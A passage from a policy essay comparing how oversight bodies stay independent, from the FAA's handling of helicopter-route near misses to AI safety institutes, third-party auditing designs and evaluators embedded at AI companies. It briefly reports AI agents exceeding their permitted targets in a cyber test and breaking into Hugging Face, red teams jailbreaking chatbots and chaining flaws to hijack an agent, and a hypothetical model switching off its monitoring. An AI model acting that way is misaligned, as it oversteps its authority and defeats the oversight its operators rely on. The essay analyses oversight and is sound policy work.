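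The FAA's own records contained warnings. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on the two routes near the airport came within 500 feet of a plane 348 times. An FAA system designed to automatically flag risky encounters produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Air Traffic Organization staff reviewed them and classified none as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers had also reported close calls. The reviewers had mostly looked at whether anyone had broken a rule, not at how dangerous the encounter was.

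After a near miss in 2013, a group of controllers at the airport proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4, and they did so again in later years. Managers did not adopt the proposal, and members of the group recalled getting little explanation. The controllers also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying that hotspots concern movements on the ground.

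The FAA's own rules required it to review the helicopter routes every year, but the agency could not show the board any record of a review for Washington.

The board found a similar weakness after the crash. The Department of Transportation requires alcohol tests within two hours of a fatal accident where possible, and drug tests within four. The Air Traffic Organization took nearly three and a half hours to decide it had to test its controllers, who had gone home by then. It tested them for drugs the next day and never tested for alcohol. Under the guidance for airlines that the FAA regulates, the supervisor on the scene makes the decision.

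Some staff told investigators they feared retaliation for raising safety concerns. One safety specialist, who would speak only after retiring, described incidents that should have been reported but were not.

The board called for outside checks on the Air Traffic Organization but did not assess how well the FAA's in-house oversight office had worked. It wanted the Department of Transportation's inspector general to audit the organization's safety system and publish the results, and an independent panel to review its safety culture. In December 2025 the FAA announced a single safety management system for the whole agency. This may help lessons spread, but it does not change who the overseers report to.

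A separate regulator might not have prevented the collision. The army did not know how often its helicopters came close to airliners, because it did not collect the data, and the airline had no access to the FAA's best records. The FAA's own controllers understood the danger first, but no one outside their line of management had to listen to them.

### What the lasting splits share

The most important factors seem to be who appoints the overseers and who can abolish their jobs. NRC members need the Senate's approval and Japan's commissioners need parliament's, and abolishing either body would take a new law. The heads of BOEM and BSEE were chosen by an Interior Secretary. An earlier Secretary had created both bureaus by order, so another order was enough to merge them. To put NATS back under its regulator, the British government would have to deal with the company's private shareholders.

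A law can make a regulator hard to abolish, but the government can still move work out of its control. Japan's regulator is intact but no longer controls the age limit for reactors. The NRC is also intact, but some developers no longer need its permission to run a test reactor.

Interior's revenue office is an exception to the legal pattern, because an order created it too. But it reports to a different assistant secretary from the offshore bureaus, its work was largely separate before 2010, and even the officials who wanted the merger agreed it should stay separate. To last, a split seems to need either legal protection or a boundary that people on both sides find convenient.

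Funding is a weaker guide to whether a split will last. The NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and Britain's Civil Aviation Authority also charges the industry. Fees give a regulator some distance from the ministry that promotes the industry, but they also make it depend on having companies to charge. That could become a problem for the NRC if many developers take their designs to the Department of Energy. A separate budget is not essential, since the surviving revenue office gets its money through the same department as the bureaus that merged.

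Even a fully separate overseer often depends on the body it is examining for information. The NTSB has a legal right to evidence, yet Homendy reported that the FAA repeatedly failed to provide information, sometimes after agreeing to do so. According to the Washington Examiner's report on the board's meeting, investigators had to request detailed collision-risk data from the Air Traffic Organization, whose safety record they were examining. The NRC partly avoids this problem by placing its own inspectors at every nuclear power station.

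The NTSB was once part of the Department of Transportation. Congress made it independent in 1975, and it has remained independent since, with no power to issue orders. It can publish without the FAA's consent, and the Transportation Department must by law reply to its recommendations. On 11 March 2025 it published an urgent recommendation to close part of Route 4 whenever planes were using runway 33. Three days later the FAA removed that stretch from its charts altogether. The crash had already forced the FAA to restrict the airspace, so the recommendation met little resistance. But the controllers had made much the same proposal for more than a decade, and their managers did not have to answer in public.

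## Which functions do AI safety institutes combine today?

Since 2023, governments have set up bodies that test advanced AI models and, like the old reactor and drilling regulators, combine several jobs. An evaluation measures what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards against misuse hold up. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) listed four techniques. Testers can put large sets of questions to a model or have experts try to break its safeguards (red-teaming). They can also compare how well people carry out a harmful task with the model and with ordinary tools such as web search, or give tasks to an AI agent, a system that makes plans and uses software with little human help. In an early test, the Institute scored models on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

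*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (DSIT, 2023) explains why Britain's science and technology ministry wanted a public body to test AI. AI companies ran most evaluations themselves, to no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also required national security knowledge that only governments have. The ministry wanted evaluations free of commercial pressure, but it also expected the Institute to "pave the way for increased adoption" of AI in Britain.

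### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after their release, does its own research, gives grants to other researchers and briefs governments on what it finds. It also publishes Inspect, a free software tool for running evaluations. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and ministers renamed it in February 2025. It evaluated 16 models in its first year, and by mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

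The AI Safety Institute is not a regulator, and it has always said that it does not certify models. In a review of its first year, it wrote that its tests "are not 'government safety certificates'" and that it never endorses a model's safety. Companies decide whether to release a model. The Institute keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests, and it publishes only some of its results.

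*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the Institute also has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Companies therefore control access, one of the four things that decide how far a checker can be trusted. The government controls two others, appointment and pay. The Institute controls the fourth, publication, within limits set by commercial and national secrets.

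### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American body, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and guidelines. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Lutnick's announcement made it the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing, and also gave it the tasks of assessing foreign AI systems and guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British body's, according to a column in Mint's *AI oversight*.

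CAISI's role shrank when President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security on 2 June 2026. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, writes in *CAISI Letter* that the order told the heads of the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. These agencies also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

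Companies take part voluntarily. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a law firm's briefing, advised them to plan for up to 30 days of government access to a model before release. Another law firm's briefing, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), described the NSA as administering the benchmarks.

A week after the order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments until the new process was in place, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations by then. Companies would still submit models, but the public would see much less of what the testers found. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI work with the NSA and keep publishing as far as possible.

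### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, helps both write and enforce rules. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives the Office the job of organising codes of practice for companies that make general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted the main code, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign it can use it as evidence that they comply with the Act.

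Under Article 92 of the Act, the Office can evaluate a model itself or through experts whom the Commission appoints. It can do so to check whether a company complies when the company's documents are not enough, or to investigate a serious risk to the EU as a whole. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on grounds that include refusing access to a model. The company can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

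| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Cabinet Office | NIST, in the Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Tests models | Yes, before and after release | Yes, but officials halted publication in June 2026 | Can do so to check compliance or investigate serious risks |
| Helps set standards or rules | Yes, mostly for evaluations | Yes, through NIST | Yes, through the code of practice |
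| Helps companies fix safeguards | Yes | Yes | Can support formal demands for changes |
| Can compel access | No | No | Yes |
| Can punish | No | No | Through the Commission, which imposes fines |

The British and American institutes resemble inspectors general but have no right of entry. The EU AI Office is more like the agencies in the *Withrow* line of cases, which both investigate and judge. These arrangements create different conflicts of interest.

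### Testing against one's own standard

An agency that tests against its own standard has a conflict of interest only when the standard is flawed. Such flaws may be rare in building codes, because engineers have long been correcting them, but they are much more likely in AI standards. In 2024 the Institute described evaluation as a young science with "virtually no established standards of best practice".

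Britain is a clear example of the overlap. In April 2026 the Institute evaluated Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. The same month, the technology secretary said that in July the UK would publish best practice on evaluating models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security* (2026). If an evaluation that followed this advice missed a dangerous ability, the Institute would have to criticise guidance based largely on its own work.

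Cavanaugh and Camilleri hope that Inspect will become the industry standard, and they report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it. If Inspect miscounted a certain kind of answer, all of these testers could make the same mistake, and comparing their results would not reveal it. Inspect is open source, so anyone can look for such a fault, but the Institute's confidential tests lack this safeguard.

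This conflict is sharper in the EU, because the verdict can lead to a fine. If a company follows the code of practice in every detail and its model still helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the Office might have to argue that the code it organised was too weak before it could act against the company. Having independent experts draft the code reduces the problem, since the Office's staff have less of their own work to defend, but the Commission still approved the result.

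These institutions hold both roles, but that is not evidence that any tester has been lenient with a model to protect a standard.

### Repairing safeguards and then judging them

The companies and the testers have both described their work together first-hand, and with some pride. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents the company's work with the two institutes as a way to build more secure systems. LLMBase's summary of that account, *OpenAI CAISI UK AISI partnership strengthens AI security through joint red teaming*, describes what the British testers did between May and August 2025, before and around the release of GPT-5.

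They examined the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks. OpenAI gave them prototypes of unreleased safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and a view of its internal monitoring. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, which led to engineering fixes, changes to its policy enforcement, and further training of the classifiers that detect dangerous requests. Another summary, BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), describes roughly weekly meetings and repeated cycles of probing, strengthening and retesting.

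According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both institutes also tested successive versions of its classifiers before it released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. CyberScoop reported that one weakness they found was so serious that Anthropic rebuilt its whole safeguard system instead of patching it.

This is hard to fault as security work, and it shows the insider's advantage again. The testers found holes that attackers might have used, and the companies closed them before or soon after releasing the models to the public. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* similarly describes the purpose as helping "to fix vulnerabilities in AI systems before they are widely used".

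The final test is difficult because, after months of weekly meetings, the testers know which attacks they have tried and which fixes they prompted. If the safeguard now resists those attacks, that is partly their own success, and a new team might try something else. If the testers had designed the fixes themselves, judging the result would be self-review. Reporting a hole and leaving the company to fix it is closer to an ordinary audit recommendation. But the AI Security Institute also says, in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, that it conducts and funds research "to actively improve safety and security measures", so it could later be testing a safeguard whose design it paid for.

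The conflict seems to have done limited harm so far. The Institute gives no pass mark, so it has no earlier approval to defend. Its red team has also kept breaking safeguards. In spring 2026 the team got past those on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). "They actually strengthen their system with us," Davies, a member of the team, said of the companies.

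A larger worry is that the most detailed public accounts of these tests in 2025 came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which naturally described weaknesses they had already fixed. Readers learn that the institutes found a dozen problems, but not how many attempts it would have taken to find another. Repeating the last round with testers who had no part in the earlier ones, and publishing how long they took, would be an easy check on both the company and the Institute.

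### Depending on the company for access

For its first three years, the Institute could rely on the companies' goodwill. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the Institute access first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the Institute out of its pre-release tests, and that similar American bodies did get access. The Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had the model.

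Three weeks later Anthropic and OpenAI released more models. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep these from the British testers until American agencies finished their reviews. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had told CAISI to stop publishing in June. The Institute regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed it was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked about access, he said a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

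The usual concern about dependence is that a checker will soften its findings to keep a client, as the auditors in Gujarat did. In the 2026 episode, the September request reportedly came from a foreign government that wanted to go first, and had nothing to do with a harsh finding. The episode shows that companies can withdraw access overnight, but not whether the Institute has ever held back to keep that access.

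There is some evidence that the Institute passes on unwelcome news. On 3 August 2026 it told OpenAI about a cyber test in which AI agents had gone beyond the systems they were allowed to attack. The test had started nine days earlier, in simulated networks that the Institute controlled. Two of the 19 incidents involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved another company's. The Institute was reporting a failure in its own test as well as in the models, which an agency might prefer to keep quiet. But telling a company privately loses less goodwill than telling the newspapers, so this is only mild reassurance.

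Dependence may have influenced the law more than the test results. In October 2026 the government tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and require tests, with sanctions for those that refuse. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that the clause had received hardly any scrutiny and could lose Britain access to American models. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the details would be set later in secondary legislation, after consultation with industry.

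In December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was asked whether the law should force developers to allow independent testing. He replied that it would be "counterproductive" to take a legal step and lose the frontier models as a result, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. A power to inspect is worth little if the companies stop releasing their models in Britain. But this also means that the companies' ability to leave influences how strictly the government checks them. The EU has accepted the risk that companies will leave, and its powers are too new for anyone to know how it will turn out.

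### Working for a government that promotes AI

In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science and technology ministry and moved the Institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The same reorganisation created an AI Taskforce there to pursue growth, improve public services and spread the use of AI. Patrick Vallance chairs the Taskforce and reports to the Prime Minister, and Narayan leads it, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. So Narayan both announces what the Institute is testing and leads the drive for adoption. In mid-2026 the Institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

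The government also invests in the industry. In a House of Lords debate in June, a minister cited the Institute's early access to Anthropic's models and, in the same answer, £500 million going directly into British AI firms (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The Cabinet Office now shares control of that fund with the business department, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition*. Raconteur's example of a firm the fund was set up to back is Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company owned by Alphabet, whose Google models the Institute tests.

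This looks a little like the Minerals Management Service, which earned money from the companies it inspected. But Britain is not home to any of the major AI developers, so a damaging finding about an American model does not threaten a British employer in the way that closing an oil well threatened Louisiana. The column in Mint treats this distance, and the Institute's lack of commercial interests, as the Institute's main attraction. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also argues in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that honest testing serves growth, because people will not use AI that they do not trust. That seems right over ten years, but a minister who has to announce an adoption target next month may disagree.

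The American case is more worrying because the United States has both the leading companies and a government body that tests models. Budd's letter praised CAISI for showing the public how Chinese models compare with American ones, and for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". Both published evaluations it cites are of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The findings may well be accurate, and outsiders can repeat many of the tests because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models. But a government that wants its own industry to win has a reason to publish its rivals' faults, and after June 2026 the US government also controlled whether CAISI could publish anything about American models.

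Officials attributed the halt to national security, which is a good reason to keep some cyber results secret. The halt is still the clearest documented case of a government deciding what its own AI testers may tell the public.

The EU also combines these functions in one office. In 2024, the Commission announced that its AI Office would have units for regulation and for safety, and others for AI research and innovation, all reporting to the same director.

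### A mandate that ministers can change

In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research group on data and AI, published an assessment of the AI Security Institute. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the assessment found the AI Security Institute had built world-class technical capacity but still relied on voluntary cooperation and was disconnected from regulatory action, which left a gap between identifying risks and preventing them. SIGAR had the same problem in Afghanistan, although it had a legal right to the departments' records. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a separate regulator with its own powers, and the business committee reached a similar view in November.

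Ministers can change what the Institute does, which is a further weakness beyond the committee's list of things it cannot make companies do. In late 2024 the Institute welcomed a government plan to put it on a statutory footing, calling this a critical step towards "the power and independence" it needed. Two years later the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. By then, one technology secretary had renamed the Institute and focused it more on security, saying the changes would help "to unleash AI and grow the economy" (*UK AI Security Institute tackles AI*). A Prime Minister had then moved it to a new department (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*).

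Ministers have mostly used this freedom to help the Institute. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that they promised it another £120 million in October 2026. A law passed in 2023 might also have tied it to priorities that soon looked out of date. But later ministers may use the same freedom differently, as with the American offshore bureaus. The EU AI Office is better protected, since the AI Act names it and only the EU's legislators can amend the Act.

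An office that depends on ministers may also pay less attention to Parliament. In July 2026 the business committee, which was gathering evidence on AI, asked to meet the Institute. In September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained to de Zoete that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the Institute had then offered a date when MPs would be away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The delay may have been only poor scheduling in the weeks after the reorganisation. GAO, which works for Congress, would have had good reason to reply sooner.

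## Should the body that sets AI safety standards also run the tests?

None of the AI safety institutes builds the models it tests, so a British tester who finds that a chatbot will help someone make a weapon is criticising an American company's work. The housing manager, by contrast, could not report a shallow foundation without admitting to having paid for it. An institute reviews its own work only when it assesses the guidance it writes, the tests it designs or the advice it gives companies about their safeguards.

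The AI company is the closer counterpart of BRR because it builds the model, usually writes the model's safety rules, runs most of the tests and announces the results. The lessons of Aceh and Enron therefore apply most directly to whoever checks the companies.

Lessons from inspecting construction projects apply less well to AI testing because AI models are replaced so quickly. An inspector who doubts a report on a building's foundation can dig up the foundation two years later. Leading AI companies release a new model about every two months on average, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for licensing private testers. By the time a second tester starts work, the company's customers may have switched to another model.

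### One public institute does both jobs

The main argument for having one body set AI safety standards and run the tests is that few people can test an advanced AI model well. Kalkar and colleagues write that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with AI companies' own staff and contractors. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up Britain's AI Security Institute, told CEPA, a think tank, that the Institute owed its success to early political support, freedom to operate, money and talented people. The Institute hired some of those people from Google DeepMind and other leading labs. Dividing such a team between a standards office and a testing office would probably leave both offices weak.

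Supporters can also argue that people learn to write good standards by testing. In July 2025 CAISI, the US institute, looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI reports that the testers found two, but at first thought the product's other protections would stop attackers from using them. The testers then got around those protections by combining the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. Before this test, someone writing a testing standard might well have told testers to stop once they had judged a flaw unusable.

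Evidence from other industries supports the same conclusion. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) reports that regulators in fields such as aviation and healthcare learned from continued access to companies' information, which helped them write more standardised guidelines and, over time, hand some of the auditing to private firms. The paper advises AI safety institutes to build their expertise by auditing models themselves.

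Governments appoint the heads of these institutes and taxpayers fund them, so a company cannot dismiss a tester or cut the budget. Their access to models is weaker, because the British and American institutes have no power to require companies to provide them. The institutes can publish only as long as the government tolerates it, as CAISI's experience in June 2026 showed.

Combining the jobs also carries any mistake in the standard into the test. Suppose ten models could each help someone sabotage a power station, and the institute's standard test detects this ability in eight of them. A second laboratory running the same test would pass the same two dangerous models. If a second team designed its own test, which also detected eight in ten, and the two tests missed models for unrelated reasons, an average of only 0.4 of the ten models would pass both. Real testers read the same research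 and make similar mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. A government gets this gain only if the second organisation uses a different method.

### Public standards and private testers

Kalkar and colleagues want public bodies to supervise a market of private testers, on the principle that "those who set rules do not apply them". Their example is an AI tutor for schools that a company has built on a large developer's model.

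Lawmakers would first decide which uses of AI are risky enough to need outside testing, and a standards body would set minimum requirements for the tests. A licensing body would approve testers for particular kinds of work, so a specialist in classroom tools would need separate approval to test a model's hacking skills. The licensing body would inspect some of the testers' work but would not test AI systems itself. The maker of an AI tutor, for example, would pay into a compulsory fund, and the fund's administrator would choose a tester from those that had submitted plans. The company could object that the tester was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, but it could not choose a more lenient one.

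The plan would list the information the tester needed. If the company refused to supply something, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. A tester who still lacked the evidence could report that, so a company could not pass by withholding records. The company and the licensing body would receive the full report, and the public would get a statement of what the tester examined, the overall result and its limits. Testers would earn the same whatever they found, which would avoid the incentive SIGAR may have had to find more waste.

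Kalkar and colleagues designed the fund with credit ratings in mind. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could try another. The Gujarat experiment also supports this part of the scheme. Auditors there reported far more accurately when they were assigned at random and paid centrally.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a similar division for the companies that build the most advanced models. They want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", whose standards the government would approve and which could withdraw a tester's accreditation. It would resemble the board that Congress created to oversee company auditors after Enron. Their rules on conflicts of interest include these:

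- The lead auditor holds no shares directly in the company, and other team members disclose any that they hold.
- The audit firm keeps its auditing strictly apart from consulting.
- People wait for a period before moving between an auditor and a company, in either direction.
- The audit firm does not depend on any single client for a large share of its income.

Financial auditors typically limit income from any one client to 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI auditors may need a higher limit because there are so few leading developers. They would also let people who had recently left an AI company do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor. These exceptions are reasonable while the field is small, but they are also the easiest way a company could gain influence over its auditor.

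Some of the rules already appear in AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues call the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, produced AEF-1 and recommends it as a basis for contracts between testers and companies. Under AEF-1, testers disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company, and their pay does not depend on the result. They also choose their own methods, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake. But testers wrote AEF-1 for themselves, so they have the same kind of stake in it that the British institute has in its own guidance.

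Even a fully independent tester can learn only a limited amount in a few weeks. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the peak of current practice, the tester relies heavily on the company's own statements and cannot detect deliberate concealment. They estimate very roughly that such an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. The second level takes months, rests mainly on evidence the auditor gathers directly, and might cost $1 million or more. They don't insist that someone other than the audited company pay until the third level, which is not yet feasible. Kalkar and colleagues would require this from the start, which seems wiser, since testers' habits will be harder to change once they have regular clients.

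American states have adopted parts of this design. Under a California law of September 2026, a state agency can designate qualified testers, but no company has to use them. Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, but its law doesn't name a body to approve the auditors. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would combine these parts. The Commerce Department would license private testers to assess the largest developers every six months, and CAISI would develop standards.

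The main difficulty is that many of the bodies in the full scheme do not exist yet, as Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge. Their plan has eight kinds of organisation or panel, not counting lawmakers, regulators, courts and the companies themselves. England split its local audit system among fewer bodies, and for years none of them made sure councils' audits finished on time.

### A standards body with the industry's support

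CEPA reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called for a US-led forum to set standards, and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has supported creating a US standards body. Both proposals concern standards, so a government could accept either one and still have its own institute run the tests.

The case for giving AI companies a large role is that they know how their models work and what they will release next. A standard that officials wrote without them might be out of date within months. The American power industry already works this way. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation develops grid standards with the industry and checks whether companies follow them. A federal commission must approve the standards and can send them back.

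Stein and colleagues found that telecommunications firms and power companies shared information and sped up the writing of standards where this suited their commercial interests. They also found that oil companies did not always share what they had learned about climate change, and that Enron's auditors kept what they knew to themselves. An AI company would gain from a common format for reporting test results, because it could then fill in one form for every government, but it would gain much less from a standard that delayed its next model.

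Paying for such a body is easier than making it independent. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Meta funded its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust it could not revoke, and nobody can end a board member's contract without the trustees' consent. These terms protect members day to day, but the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust. If several AI companies funded a standards body together, each would be less able to threaten it, although they might all prefer lenient standards.

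If the companies wrote the standards and a public institute did the testing, the institute would have no standards of its own to defend, so it could say bluntly that a model had met the standard and was still dangerous. It would then need some way of getting the standard changed, as the federal commission can for the grid by rejecting a standard.

### Let the risk decide

Stein and colleagues doubt that one answer suits every test. They compared nine auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one in the EU, covering areas such as aircraft, medical software, nuclear cybersecurity, company accounts and radio devices. For each, they recorded who designed the audit, who collected the evidence and who judged it. They also rated each industry on possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risks, the cost of checking companies' claims and the sensitivity of the information.

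Where these were high, public bodies did more of the work themselves. In aviation, they are heavily involved at every stage. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors.

Under this approach, public testers or government-appointed specialists would test AI models for the most serious dangers, especially where a test needs access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight would review company governance, do most security checks and run standard sets of test questions.

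The study describes who audits in each industry but, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge, does not measure whether the audits work. They assume that a regime works better when the type of auditor suits the risk. That is plausible, but nine cases cannot show it, and governments may have divided the work as they did for historical reasons.

Their staffing estimates are also rough. They counted each public body's audit staff and scaled the number to the size of the American AI industry, then about $25 billion a year. Aviation implied 600 to 900 people and medical devices 100 to 200. Nuclear cybersecurity implied 1,250 to 2,000, but that figure comes from an office of about 40, multiplied at least thirtyfold. Their safest conclusion is that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of auditors. Britain's institute, with about 100 technical staff, would be too small to test every serious risk in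 every leading model.

Someone also has to decide which tests are too important to leave to private firms. Stein and colleagues want the institutes to do critical tests and review other auditors' work. If an institute also decided which tests were critical, it would be choosing how much work to keep for its own staff while judging its competitors, as England's Audit Commission did. Lawmakers could avoid this by deciding which tests are critical themselves.

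### The designs compared

The table applies the four questions to each design. The entries for the industry body assume that the companies fund it voluntarily and that no law gives it further powers.

| Design | Who appoints the testers? | Who pays? | Who controls access? | Who decides on publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One public institute | The government | Taxpayers | The companies, unless a law compels them | The institute, unless ministers intervene |
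| Public standards, private testers | The fund's administrator, from a licensed list | The companies, through a compulsory fund | The law, with an arbitrator for disputes | Fixed rules, with a short statement for the public |
| Industry-backed body | The body's board, or a public institute | The companies, by agreement | The companies | Whatever the members agree |
| Split by risk | The government for critical tests, and a mixture for the rest | Taxpayers and industry fees | The law, if lawmakers guarantee access | Different rules for public and private testers |

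A legal right of access to companies' models matters more than the choice between these designs. Without it, an institute that gave up writing standards would still have to ask the companies for their models, and so would a licensed private tester. A government with 100 good testers and no right of access would gain more from an access law than from a new standards body.

While an institute only gives advice, its attachment to its own guidance does limited harm, and its testers' knowledge is very useful in writing that guidance. The case for separating standards from tests becomes stronger when a failed test can lead to a fine, because companies will then dispute the standard itself. The EU has already reached this stage, and the testing powers that the British government has proposed would bring Britain closer to it.

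### Evaluators inside the companies

Meanwhile, the companies have made their own arrangements. OpenAI began supporting outside evaluations of early versions of its models with GPT-4. In July 2026, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that tests AI, investigated with a researcher from another non-profit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones is not neutral, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the investigators themselves acknowledged the limitation of relying on AI agents.

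In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to bring independent evaluators into their offices. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk teams have. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of how its models are built.

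Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to redact information in narrow categories that the two defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Others have less freedom, and those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before they publish.

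Anthropic compared the scheme to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for the state, and a bank cannot choose or remove them, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. METR's work is more public, though, since American regulators generally keep bank examination reports confidential.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will examine the alignment of OpenAI's models (whether they do as they should) and how the company monitors them. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training.

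OpenAI's terms with Apollo give it more control than Anthropic has over METR. Apollo has published its terms in some detail, and thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes them. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. According to OpenAI's announcement, the company may also ask for a delay in publication.

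The terms on interviews are stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that a model once tried to switch off its own monitoring, for example, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but readers may not learn what the engineer said.

OpenAI also chooses which employees the assessors may talk to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx thought interviews mattered because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to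 other employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

In September, Altman had promised "employee-like access". The newsletter writer thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but concluded that the terms fall short of that promise. That seems fair, though Apollo's right to describe what it could not see is still useful. Under the old system in Gujarat, a reader could not tell which measurements the auditors had invented.

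Both companies chose their own evaluators, and neither scheme is backed by a law requiring the company to invite them back. An embedded evaluator is therefore more like BRR's Anti-Corruption Unit than an outside inspector, although METR has a right to publish, a protection the unit lacked.

### Can a tester help and then judge?

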